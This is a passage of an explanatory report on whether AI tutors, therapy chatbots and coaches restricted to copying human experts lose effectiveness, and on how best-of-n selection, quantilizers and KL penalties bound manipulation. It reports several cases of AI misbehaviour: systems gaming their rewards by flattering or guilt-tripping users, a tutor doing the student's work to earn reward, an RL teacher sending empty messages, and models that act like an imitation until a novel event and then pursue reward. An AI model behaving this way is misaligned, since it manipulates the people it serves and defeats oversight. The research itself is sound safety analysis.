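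Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad examples helped in some of the settings, but in others it backfired and led to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the results do not show how often a commercial assistant would behave this way, and real people may reward manipulation less reliably than the simulated users did. Still, the experiments show that a model can single out vulnerable people without a long-term plan. A model trained only to copy good counsellors would have no incentive to do this.

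### Do people prefer flattery?

The published version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. Half used a version of GPT-4o that took their side, and half used one that did not.

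Participants who talked to the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also liked it better. In the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

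These figures probably exaggerate what a frank assistant would lose. The researchers instructed the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A good human adviser would be kinder than that, and would sometimes agree with the user. Perhaps more surprisingly, people were only 13% less inclined to return after an AI had condemned their behaviour for eight rounds. Participants also reported only their intentions, and nobody checked whether they came back.

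Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. A model that faithfully copied those advisers would flatter much less than today's assistants, and might lose some users as a result. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The label made no significant difference to how much the advice changed participants' judgement of who was right. This supports one premise of the ceiling argument, that the same words have about the same effect whoever sends them.

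Friendliness has a more complicated effect than flattery. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a 2025 study that Hannah Kirk led with the UK AI Security Institute, varied a model's relationship-seeking behavior, such as mirroring the user's emotions. The researchers added a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Multiplying the pattern by a larger number made the model more relationship-seeking, and a negative number made it avoid relationships, so the researchers could compare the effects of different doses.

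About 3,500 people talked to these models over a month. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about the institute's research, reports that over time people wanted to talk to the AI more but enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations briefly improved their mood but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. They became most attached to models that were moderately relationship-seeking.

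Because users can keep wanting a companion while liking it less, a company that trained on daily ratings would see them decline and might change course, while one that trained on return visits would see no problem. But the finding about moderate doses suggests that a rival gains little by making its companion as relationship-seeking as possible. Warm people are moderately relationship-seeking too, so a model that copied them might come close to the most attractive level without any training on engagement, though nobody has tested this directly.

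### When the tactics backfire

Pressuring users can increase engagement in the short term but drive users away later. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how six apps (Polybuzz, Character.ai, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish) respond when a user says goodbye. They answered more than a third of the farewells with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. Flourish, a wellness app and the only one of the six without paid extras, did not do this.

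The researchers then tried the same tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. The same farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. Like the preference for flattery, this last result is evidence about intentions, and some people who say they will leave an app don't.

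A company that trains its assistant on session length would therefore learn to use guilt, while one that trains on use a month later might learn to avoid it, if its data clearly show the users it lost. Measuring later makes optimizing for outcomes somewhat less worrying, but only for tactics that users resent. Flattery makes people trust the assistant more, so measuring over a longer period would not discourage it in the same way.

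Companion chatbots may also be less habit-forming than their reputation suggests. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to chat with a companion daily and others to play word games. Sixty-five people from each group answered a later survey. Of these, 14 had kept using the chatbot after the study ended, and 40 had kept playing the games. At the time of the survey, 6 were still using the chatbot and about 26 were still playing.

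The groups were small, and the researchers assigned the participants' activity. People who download a companion app usually want company and are probably more likely to get attached. Still, the result counts against the idea that anyone who tries a chatbot that converses well will get hooked.

Features other than the conversation do much to keep people on these apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Linky also ranks its users on leaderboards. Other apps send notifications, or have the character say it was worried while the user was away. A company could add most of these features to a model that only copies people. They would help it compete, but would also bring back some of the pressure that the limit was meant to remove.

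Older platforms have more experience with long-term effects. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected evidence from industry and academic experts on how social media and similar services choose what to show. It concluded that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, and that adding other signals, such as quality measures or surveys of what people want to see, can increase it further. Chai's results fit this pattern, because avoiding replies that users rejected increased retention twice as much as prolonging the conversation did.

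### Assistants that nobody needs to enjoy

Engagement may hardly matter to business customers. A firm that buys a coding assistant wants working software, preferably in fewer messages, and a law firm has no reason to pay for an assistant that makes its lawyers want to chat. These buyers can often compare how well products do the work, so an assistant that keeps people talking has no advantage and may well be a nuisance.

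Such products are not a good example for a company that wants to rely on imitation, however, because developers also train them on outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests. Nie and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning works well on practical tasks because developers can check the results.

A tutoring company that sold only to schools would not have to compete on flattery and daily streaks, but schools would compare its students' exam results with those of rivals that had trained their assistants on exam results.

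## Do teaching, therapy and coaching need more than copied experts?

Schools buy tutoring software to change what students know, and people see therapists and health coaches for help changing how they feel or live. These customers are paying for influence, so if it is limited, they could miss out on better grades or better health, and the developer could lose sales. How much they would lose depends on how well an AI that copies experts does the job, and on how much training on results would add.

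### A therapy chatbot that copies experts

Researchers at Dartmouth College made the chatbot Therabot by fine-tuning a language model on therapy dialogues written by experts, so it resembles the copying coach. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) mentions 106 people, apparently counting only those who used the chatbot.) Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

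No group in the trial saw human therapists, so the trial can't show that a copied therapist is as good as a real one. Participants said they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a professional, but people can also trust a poor therapist.

Older chatbots have also done better than weak comparisons. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depressive symptoms and mixed results for anxiety. In one of these trials, college students used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks. Their depression scores fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more than those of students who received only information, but anxiety scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

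Still, a waiting list is a fair comparison for someone who would otherwise get no treatment. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, Heinz and colleagues suggested three reasons for their result: Therabot draws on tested psychotherapies, it can hold an open-ended conversation, and people can use it whenever they like. None of these requires training the chatbot on whether clients recovered.

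### Copying the best practitioners

An AI that copies practitioners can do better than the average one if the developer chooses whom to copy. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant introduced among 5,179 customer support agents and found that it made agents more productive and customers happier. Newer and less skilled agents benefited most, and the most skilled hardly benefited. The usual explanation is that the assistant had learned from the company's top performers, so it passed their habits on to beginners and had little to teach the top performers.

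This fits the ceiling argument and suggests a cheap way to improve the copying coach. The company could rank its human tutors by their pupils' exam results and copy only the best. But a tutor with thirty pupils may look excellent by luck, so the company would need several years of results to choose well.

Expert workers may also perform worse when they work with such a system. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which weaker customer service agents became faster and better with an AI assistant, while the top fifth received lower customer ratings. The researchers think the assistant disrupted how these top agents divided their attention between several chats. Bad advice seems a less likely cause, because they followed the assistant's suggestions less than other agents did.

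Fine-tuning a model on poor demonstrations can make it worse. Scarlatos and colleagues had GPT-4o grade tutoring replies from 1 to 10. A small open model scored 7.20 before fine-tuning and 4.73 after learning to copy the human tutors in their dataset, many of whom wrote short replies and simply told the student to try again. When the same model learned to copy GPT-4o's tutoring instead, it scored 8.93. GPT-4o may have favoured replies that resembled its own, but the drop after copying the human tutors is large. When a tutor trained by imitation does badly, the cause may therefore lie more in its demonstrators than in imitation itself.

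### AI tutors against human tutors

Unlike the Therabot trial, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI directly against human experts, in this case tutors. It analysed results from 2,383 people who answered questions modelled on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Each participant took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions and no help. The human tutors taught by video call and the AI tutors by text.

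Students with AI tutors improved by 0.58 percentage points less than students with human tutors (90% interval from 2.18 less to 1.03 more). The researchers had decided to count any difference within about 4 points as equivalent, and the whole interval is well within that range. The results were also equivalent on the mathematics questions alone, but not on the verbal questions, where human tutors had the higher average. AI tutoring beat the videos by about 6 points, or between one and a half and two more correct answers out of 27.

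Handshake AI, the company that funded the research, measured learning immediately after the lesson, so nobody knows how much of it lasted. The study also had no group that practised alone, so practice could account for some of the gain.

The AI tutors were ordinary commercial and open models with simple instructions, so their success is not evidence for pure imitation. It suggests, however, that a human-level limit would reduce performance little here. Assistants with no such limit clearly beat human experts in political conversations but only matched them in an hour of exam tutoring. Northcutt and colleagues point out that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of the seven subject areas, but it was a different tutor in each area, and the best of 13 will often beat that average by chance.

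A limit on speed might do more harm than a limit on skill. In the mathematics sessions, students whose AI tutor replied faster sent more messages, students who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and students who solved more problems learned more. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis and did not appear in the verbal sessions. The slowest AI tutor typically took 31 seconds to reply. The cap that limited a persuasive AI to the level of coached debaters made it wait about three times as long, a delay that would allow fewer than 40 replies in an hour's lesson.

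*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a smaller trial, in five British secondary schools, of something closer to a copied expert. The 165 pupils got help when they answered a mathematics question wrong. Some received a prepared hint, while others chatted with a human tutor or with LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. Human tutors checked every message from LearnLM and rewrote it where needed until they would have been happy to send it themselves. The tutors approved about three quarters of the messages with no changes or only a tiny one.

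| Help the pupil received | Correct on the same question, straight afterwards | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may be equal. Pupils received only messages that an expert was willing to send, which imposed a kind of human-level limit, yet they learned at least as much as they did from experts alone. The checking also took up expert tutors' time, although most of them said the system's most useful feature was letting them help several pupils at once.

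Human tutors may add something that software lacks. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) compared pupils who had both human and AI tutoring with pupils who had only AI tutoring, and reports an average improvement of 61% in performance on a standardized test. In the British trial, about a fifth of the tutors' changes to LearnLM's messages adjusted the tone, for instance by greeting a pupil they had met before. A model could learn to do this by copying these tutors, provided it can remember earlier lessons.

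Health coaching has produced a similar tie over a much longer period. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) with 368 adults at risk of diabetes. After 12 months, 31.7% of people referred to an automated coach had met a combined target for weight, exercise and blood sugar, compared with 31.9% of those referred to human coaches. According to *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, people were more likely to start and finish the automated programme, but this did not lead to better health, so completion rates alone would have been a misleading way to compare the two programmes.

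### Tutors trained on simulated students

The evidence that training on results makes better tutors comes mostly from simulations in which another language model plays the student. Scarlatos and colleagues trained their tutor in two stages. In the first, it learned to copy GPT-4o's tutoring. This greatly improved its grades for teaching quality, but the predicted chance that the student's next answer would be correct was no higher than with a model trained to copy human tutors. That chance rose in the second stage, which used the predictions as part of the reward.

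Two university students also ranked replies by how likely a student was to answer correctly after each one. On average they ranked the trained tutor's replies above those of the human tutors, but they hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). If people can't agree on which reply will help, a model's predictions are an unreliable substitute for asking real students.

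*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* rewarded whole conversations. After each conversation, the simulated student attempted the problem several times, and the tutor's reward was

s − λ if any of the judges rejected the conversation, and s otherwise,

where s is the share of attempts that were correct. The judges were language models that checked whether the tutor had given the answer away and whether it had been helpful. The number λ sets the penalty for failing these checks.

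Suppose that telling the student the answer makes s equal to 0.9, while a good hint makes it 0.5. With λ = 0, telling earns more. With λ = 0.75, telling earns 0.15 and the hint still earns 0.5. The trained tutors behaved much as this example would suggest:

| How the tutor learned | Improvement in the simulated student's success, in points | Conversations that gave the answer away |
|---|---|---|
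| Reward with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Reward with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Reward with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Reward with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Imitating conversations that the judges had accepted | 8.9 | 36.0% |

With a moderate penalty, the rewarded tutor helped the simulated student more than the imitating one and gave away fewer answers. This is the clearest sign that outcome training can improve teaching. But the imitating tutor had copied a language model's conversations instead of an expert teacher's, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not test any tutor with real students.

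*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these systems, trained a tutor on more demanding simulated students, who each responded to only one style of teaching. For example, one student wanted the tutor to explain his latest mistake, and another wanted to see how each step fitted into the overall plan. If the tutor used the wrong style or gave away the answer, the student learned nothing from that message and said what was wrong with it. Training the tutor raised the students' average score after a lesson from 48.6% to 69.0%.

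Much of this gain may come from learning to obey these complaints. A version of the tutor trained only on students without preferences reached 52.0%. But the full version also beat that version when teaching students without preferences (76.2% against 63.1%), so it had learned something more general about teaching. Human teachers preferred its replies to the untrained model's in 79.6% of comparisons, though they were judging only the replies. Real students may also differ from simulated ones in more than their preferred style. Real students forget things, get bored, and rarely explain exactly what was wrong with a lesson.

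### Exercise prompts chosen by results

A large trial with people exists for a much simpler kind of coaching. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers in a trial called PEARL and analysed the results of 7,711. Participants in three of the four groups received one message a day encouraging them to walk more. The messages came from a library of about 155, which behavioural scientists had written or approved. The groups differed in how the system chose the day's message:

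- The random group received a message on a random theme, in the morning or afternoon.
- For the fixed group, the system followed rules based on a theory of behaviour change. It asked people at the start what stopped them from exercising, and then favoured messages about those obstacles.
- For the adaptive group, it used reinforcement learning to choose one of six themes and one of two times of day.
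- The control group received none of these messages.

The reward for the adaptive system was the change in a person's steps over the next 24 hours, compared with their usual number. If *y* is the number of steps after the message and *b* is the usual number for that time and type of day, then

reward = (*y* − *b*) / *b*.

A rise from 5,000 steps to 5,500 therefore earns 0.1. The system learned from everyone in its group and updated its rules every week.

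After one month, people in the adaptive group walked 296 more steps a day than the control group and 238 more than the fixed group. The 238-step lead, about two or three minutes of walking, is the closest thing to a measured advantage of learning from results over following expert rules. After two months, the adaptive group still walked 210 more steps a day than the control group, but its lead over the fixed and random groups was no longer statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the adaptive system outperformed fixed rules, but this holds only for the first month, and their main planned comparison was at two months.

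The advantage may have shrunk because people got used to the messages. PEARL's training was close to myopic because each message was scored on a single day's results, and a message that works today may make people ignore later ones. The participants were volunteers who owned Fitbits, and 86% were women.

An earlier trial, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention*, supports the general approach. It tested text messages on people with both diabetes and depression. The group that got messages chosen by an adaptive system improved significantly, while steps increased by 1.6% in the group that got random messages and 3.9% in the control group.

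The experts' fixed rules in PEARL did no better than choosing messages at random, so the adaptive system didn't have to be very good to beat them. A human coach who talked to each person every week would have been a much harder test. None of these trials gave one group of people a model trained only to copy experts and another group the same model trained on results. That comparison would show how much effectiveness a model loses when it is limited to copying experts.

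### Why good results are hard to train on

PEARL used step count as its outcome, which was unusually convenient. A tracker counts steps automatically, the count arrives within a day, and walking more is close to what the user wanted. The outcomes that matter in teaching and therapy are usually much less convenient.

The results of teaching, therapy and coaching arrive late. A tutoring company has to wait until May to see whether its advice in October helped. Medical trials face the same problem. The trial described in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks each, and only about half of them will receive prompts from the learning system. By comparison, Meta had about 7 million pairs of advertisements to use in learning what gets clicks.

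Results are also noisy. Suppose a company wants to know which of two versions of its tutor teaches better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of Δ points at the usual standard of significance, it needs about

16σ² / Δ²

students for each version, where σ is the standard deviation of the students' improvement. The figures from Northcutt and colleagues imply that σ was about 16 points. To detect a difference of 1 point, the company would therefore need more than 4,000 students for each version, and it would learn only which version was better. Training a model takes many such comparisons, and if the measure is a yearly exam, the model will be out of date before the first one ends.

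Even if the company could separate the tutor's effect on an exam score from the effects of the student's school, health and friends, it would still have to work out which of several thousand messages had helped. The simplest solution, giving every message equal credit, would reward misleading explanations as much as good ones.

Companies therefore tend to train on something they can measure sooner. The rewarded coach's company might reward it whenever the student's next answer is correct. Suppose she is stuck on x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The copying coach asks, as a good tutor would, for two numbers that add up to 5 and multiply to 6. She gets it wrong and has to try again. The rewarded coach has learned that harder questions lower its score, so it writes out (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 for her and asks what value of x makes x − 2 equal to zero. She answers correctly, and the coach is rewarded. By May she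 has given hundreds of correct answers without ever finding the factors herself.

If the company measures session length instead, the coach will learn to continue after the student has understood. LearnLM was not rewarded for session length, but in the British schools it sometimes kept asking pupils to explain an answer they already had, and they became frustrated and wanted to leave. Adjusting the pace accounted for 44% of the changes human tutors made to its messages. A company that rewarded session length would have counted those long conversations as successes.

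In the British trial, human tutors beat prepared hints by 26 points when pupils retried the same question, but by less than 5 points on the next topic. LearnLM's lead over human tutors grew from about 2 points on the retries to 5.5 on the next topic. A developer who looked only at the quicker measure, the retries, would overestimate the value of tutoring and could easily pick the wrong tutor.

With real students, a fast measure can even improve while learning gets worse. Northcutt and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students AI help with mathematics and no safeguards. The students did better while practising with the AI, but worse afterwards without it. In another experiment they cite, however, test scores improved after students used AI to study and write.

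A therapy company could ask clients to fill in a depression questionnaire every week and train its chatbot on the answers. That would be better than training on session length, but clients who are getting worse may stop answering, and others may say they feel better than they do to avoid disappointing a chatbot they like. A chatbot trained on these scores could learn to encourage both behaviors.

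### When the limit costs little, and when it costs a lot

Therapy is probably the strongest case for copying experts. Skilled therapists exist, many people can't get an appointment with one, and recovery takes months to measure. A chatbot only as good as a competent therapist would be a large improvement for someone on a waiting list.

The shortage of therapists doesn't protect the company from its rivals, however, because a chatbot trained on results would be just as available at three in the morning. The difficulty of measuring recovery gives the company some protection, since a rival can't easily train on something that takes months to observe. But buyers can't observe recovery quickly either, so they may prefer a rival whose clients rate it higher after each session, even if those clients recover no faster.

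The limit is a bigger competitive disadvantage when results can be measured accurately and quickly, and when experts are far from the best possible performance. Exercise prompts meet both conditions. Parts of teaching may as well, such as vocabulary practice, where an app can check a week later whether a learner still remembers a word. An app with many users could learn from millions of these checks how best to space practice, which no human tutor could work out from her own pupils.

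In more complicated work, it is harder to tell how much an AI could improve on experts. *Optimizing Health Coaching for Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Using Machine Learning* fitted a reinforcement learning model to the records of 177 patients, with blood sugar and quality of life as the reward. The model recommended the same step as the human coach for only 17.5% of patients at the first stage of coaching and 14.1% at the second. The coach may have been missing many opportunities, or 177 patients may have been too few for the model to learn good advice. We can't tell which from the records, because the coach was not following the model's recommendations.

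A developer may be able to keep messages at a human level without giving up results completely. PEARL's system learned from people's step counts, but it could only choose among messages that behavioural scientists had written or approved. It could learn that a particular person responds to a reminder about planning in the afternoon, but it could not invent a more manipulative reminder.

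## Can a design go beyond copying and still bound manipulation?

PEARL's system fell between purely copying human coaches and being free to write anything that got people walking. Other designs also fall in between. Most start from a model that copies people, use some measure of success to improve on it, and limit how far the improvement can go. A tutoring company could use one to regain some of the performance it loses by copying. The safety of such a design depends on how much manipulation the limit allows when the measure of success favours manipulation.

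### Picking the best of several drafts

Chai's app and the British political experiments both used best-of-n selection, in which a reward model chooses which of n drafts the user sees.

Suppose each draft is manipulative with probability p. In the worst case, the reward model prefers manipulation to everything else, so the student sees a manipulative reply whenever at least one draft is manipulative. All n drafts are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

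chance of a manipulative reply ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1% and n is 12, the limit is 11.4%. This limit holds however inaccurate the reward model is, so nobody has to inspect the reward model to know it.

There is also a formula for how far selection moves the model from the copy. Rank every reply the copy might write from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, but the best of n has density nvⁿ⁻¹ at position v, which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives a KL divergence of

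log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and 12 drafts give 2.48 − 0.92, or about 1.57 nats. The proofs in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) imply that the true divergence is never higher than this. It is lower when the model has only a few likely replies, because the drafts then repeat each other.

The next table adds the company's gain, assuming that the drafts' effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and that the reward model ranks them perfectly.

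| Drafts | Average gain over a single draft | Divergence in nats | Highest manipulation rate if p = 1% | Highest manipulation rate if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 0.64 | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| 12 | 1.63σ | 1.57 | 11.4% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.62 | 63.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 5.91 | almost 100% | 9.5% |

Going from 12 drafts to 1,000 doubles the gain but removes nearly all the protection against a tactic that the copy uses 1% of the time. Four drafts give almost two thirds of the gain from 12, with about a third of the worst-case manipulation. A real reward model makes mistakes, which reduce the gain but not the worst case, so a cautious company has good reason to stop at a few drafts.

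The limit depends on the copy's rate of manipulation, not the tutor's. If the tutor manipulates in 1% of replies but an inaccurate copy does so in 3%, the best of the copy's 12 drafts could be manipulative 31% of the time. The risk also grows over a conversation. If one draft in a thousand is manipulative, picking the best of 12 for each reply can raise the share of 20-reply conversations that contain manipulation from about 2% to 21%.

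### Sampling from the top tenth

A quantilizer sends a random reply from the best fraction q of the replies a person might write, rather than always sending the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a system that maximizes a score.

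With q = 0.1, the quantilizer uses only the top tenth of the copy's replies. Those replies had a total probability of 0.1, which has to grow to 1, so each becomes ten times as likely. No reply can gain more than that, and therefore

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the copy's expected harm.

If a copy manipulates 1% of students, a quantilizer built from it manipulates at most 10%. Taylor also showed that quantilizing makes the best use of the score among all strategies with this guarantee.

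A limit of ten times the copy's expected harm is reassuring only if that harm is small, and rare disasters could make it large. Suppose one conversation in a million persuades a vulnerable student to cut off her family. A human tutor with 1,000 conversations a year would cause this about once in a thousand years. A copy with a million conversations a day would cause it about once a day, and the quantilizer up to ten times a day. If cutting off a family is a million times as bad as a guilt trip, this one-in-a-million risk adds as much to the copy's expected harm as a guilt trip in every conversation would.

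The company probably couldn't measure such a rare event either. If it reads 100,000 transcripts and finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000.

MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and long conversations pose the same problem. Suppose isolating a student takes three particular messages in a row, and the copy sends each with probability 1% at its point in the sequence. The probability of all three is then one in a million. If the company quantilizes each reply separately with q = 0.1, the probability of each message can rise to 10%, and that of the whole sequence to as high as one in a thousand. Quantilizing whole conversations would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but the company would have to generate and rank entire conversations in advance, including the student's side.

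Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. He split the true value of an action into the score and everything the score misses. If the demonstrators' unmeasured effects amount to an average loss of at most k, and those effects are never positive, then

true value ≥ score − k/q.

The guarantee no longer holds when demonstrators also do good that nobody measures. Suppose the company scores return visits, and tutors do 2 points of unmeasured good in 90% of their conversations and 17 points of unmeasured harm in the other 10%. On average they do slightly more good than harm. But if the harmful conversations are the ones that bring students back, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only those and does 17 points of harm in every conversation. Without a limit on unmeasured good, only faithful copying keeps a guarantee.

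Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games where the score was a poor guide to what he wanted. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. A reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents in all three games. The strictest quantilizer clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Carey nevertheless claims in the abstract that quantilizers outperformed the baselines.

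### Copying only the successful tutors

Carey's quantilizers ranked human demonstrations by score and learned to imitate the best. A tutoring company that copies only its most successful tutors is therefore building a quantilizer.

Suppose 10 of the company's 1,000 tutors make students feel guilty for leaving. If the company trains only on the 100 tutors with the most return visits, and guilt works, all 10 may be included, raising their share of the training data from 1% to 10%. If it then collects the new model's own conversations and trains on the top tenth, guilt trips could fill the whole dataset. Each round multiplies by ten the limit on how common guilt trips can be, so two rounds are enough to remove it.

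*Interactions with other approaches* argues that fine-tuning on outputs chosen for high reward is essentially the same as reinforcement learning. That seems right for repeated rounds. A single round on human transcripts is safer because the model still learns only from what people wrote, but the incentive argument no longer applies.

Whether ranking favours manipulation depends heavily on the measure used. Ranking by exam results would favour guilt trips only if they improved results. The company can also have reviewers remove manipulative transcripts before ranking. If they cut the share of such transcripts from 1% to 0.1%, the worst-case share after one round falls from 10% to 1%.

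### Penalties for departing from the copy

Most developers of commercial models use a penalty like AdLlama's instead of a strict limit. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ copied model).

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each reply a probability proportional to

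copied model's probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose the copy sends a manipulative reply 1% of the time, and that reply earns 0.4 more reward than any other. Its probability rises to 7% with β = 0.2, 36% with β = 0.1, and 97% with β = 0.05. A developer who gets β slightly wrong, or misjudges how much reward manipulation earns, can end up with a very different product.

Under the penalty, a reply the copy would never send stays at zero probability, but Cohen and colleagues explain why this offers less protection than it seems to. Imitation training makes KL(tutor ‖ copy) small, and the penalty keeps KL(new model ‖ copy) small, but neither limits KL(new model ‖ tutor). Suppose the tutor never manipulates, while the copy and the new model both do so 1% of the time. The first divergence is then 0.01 and the second is 0, but the third is infinite. The new model in this example still manipulates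 only 1% of the time, but reward can increase a behaviour that should have had zero probability.

Their main theorem says that this danger is greatest in unfamiliar situations. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible explanation of the tutor's behaviour and gives simpler explanations more credence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every explanation of the tutor has a twin. The twin behaves identically until some new event happens, such as a student mentioning an exam that didn't exist when the company recorded its tutors. After that, it does whatever earns the most reward.
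2. Until the event happens, both explanations fit the transcripts equally well, so the data can't rule out the twin.
3. The twin is only slightly more complicated, so the imitator has to give it some credence. If describing it takes 15 extra bits, it gets at least 1/32,768 of the original's credence.
4. A system trained for reward can wait for the event and then act as the twin would. This costs about 10 nats once, however long the system carries on afterwards.

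Collecting more transcripts hardly helps, because simple but unprecedented events keep happening. But no real language model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment.

They used an open model, Mixtral, to play both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning to make the student's replies sound positive, and capped its total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it sent empty messages only part of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat version in 85%.

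A divergence limit of 10 nats lets a model always do something that would otherwise happen in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that teachers in the training data stayed silent even that often. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added very little to it. Silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations, even though the same limit covered more text. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per word could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour.

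Silence is bad teaching but not manipulation, and the flawed reward made it an easy strategy for the model to find. The experiment shows that a penalty can fail to keep a model close to a human teacher, but it doesn't show that the failure will take the form of influence.

The same amount of divergence also allows very different amounts of manipulation, depending on how a system uses it. Best-of-12 selection spreads its 1.57 nats over all the replies. An optimizer that could use 1.57 nats to make one tactic more common would increase that tactic's rate much more. The table shows the highest rate each rule allows for a single reply.

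| Rule | If the copy manipulates 1% of the time | If the copy manipulates 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of at most 0.02 | 3% | 2.01% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Best of 12 drafts | 11.4% | 0.12% |
| KL divergence of at most 1.57 nats | 49% | 23% |

For rare and serious manipulation, quantilizers and best-of-n selection are much safer than a cap on divergence. The cap on total variation distance looks good for common tactics, but it limits only how often the system departs from the tutor, not how bad the departures are. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even if the copy is perfect, the only behaviour this cap makes more likely is the one with the highest expected reward.

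A penalty may not produce a better product. According to *Interactions with other approaches*, Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but did not improve the quality the score was meant to measure, compared with stopping training early.

### Asking a person when the copy is unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious copy. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the tutor and gives each reply the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three explanations put the chance of a guilt trip at 0%, 0.5% and 2%, the cautious copy uses 0%. If they put the chance of an ordinary hint at 60%, 70% and 75%, it uses 60%. The resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system stops and asks a human tutor.

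If the true explanation is in the set, the cautious copy never gives a reply more probability than the tutor would. Any limit on divergence from the copy then limits divergence from the tutor at least as tightly, which the ordinary penalty doesn't guarantee. So the trained system can't send a reply that the tutor would never send.

The company would need tutors on call, including at night. In theory the requests for help become rare over time, but new situations bring them back, often when a student most needs an answer. The guarantee also covers only what tutors never do. If some tutors sometimes use guilt to pressure students, the system may learn to do it more often.

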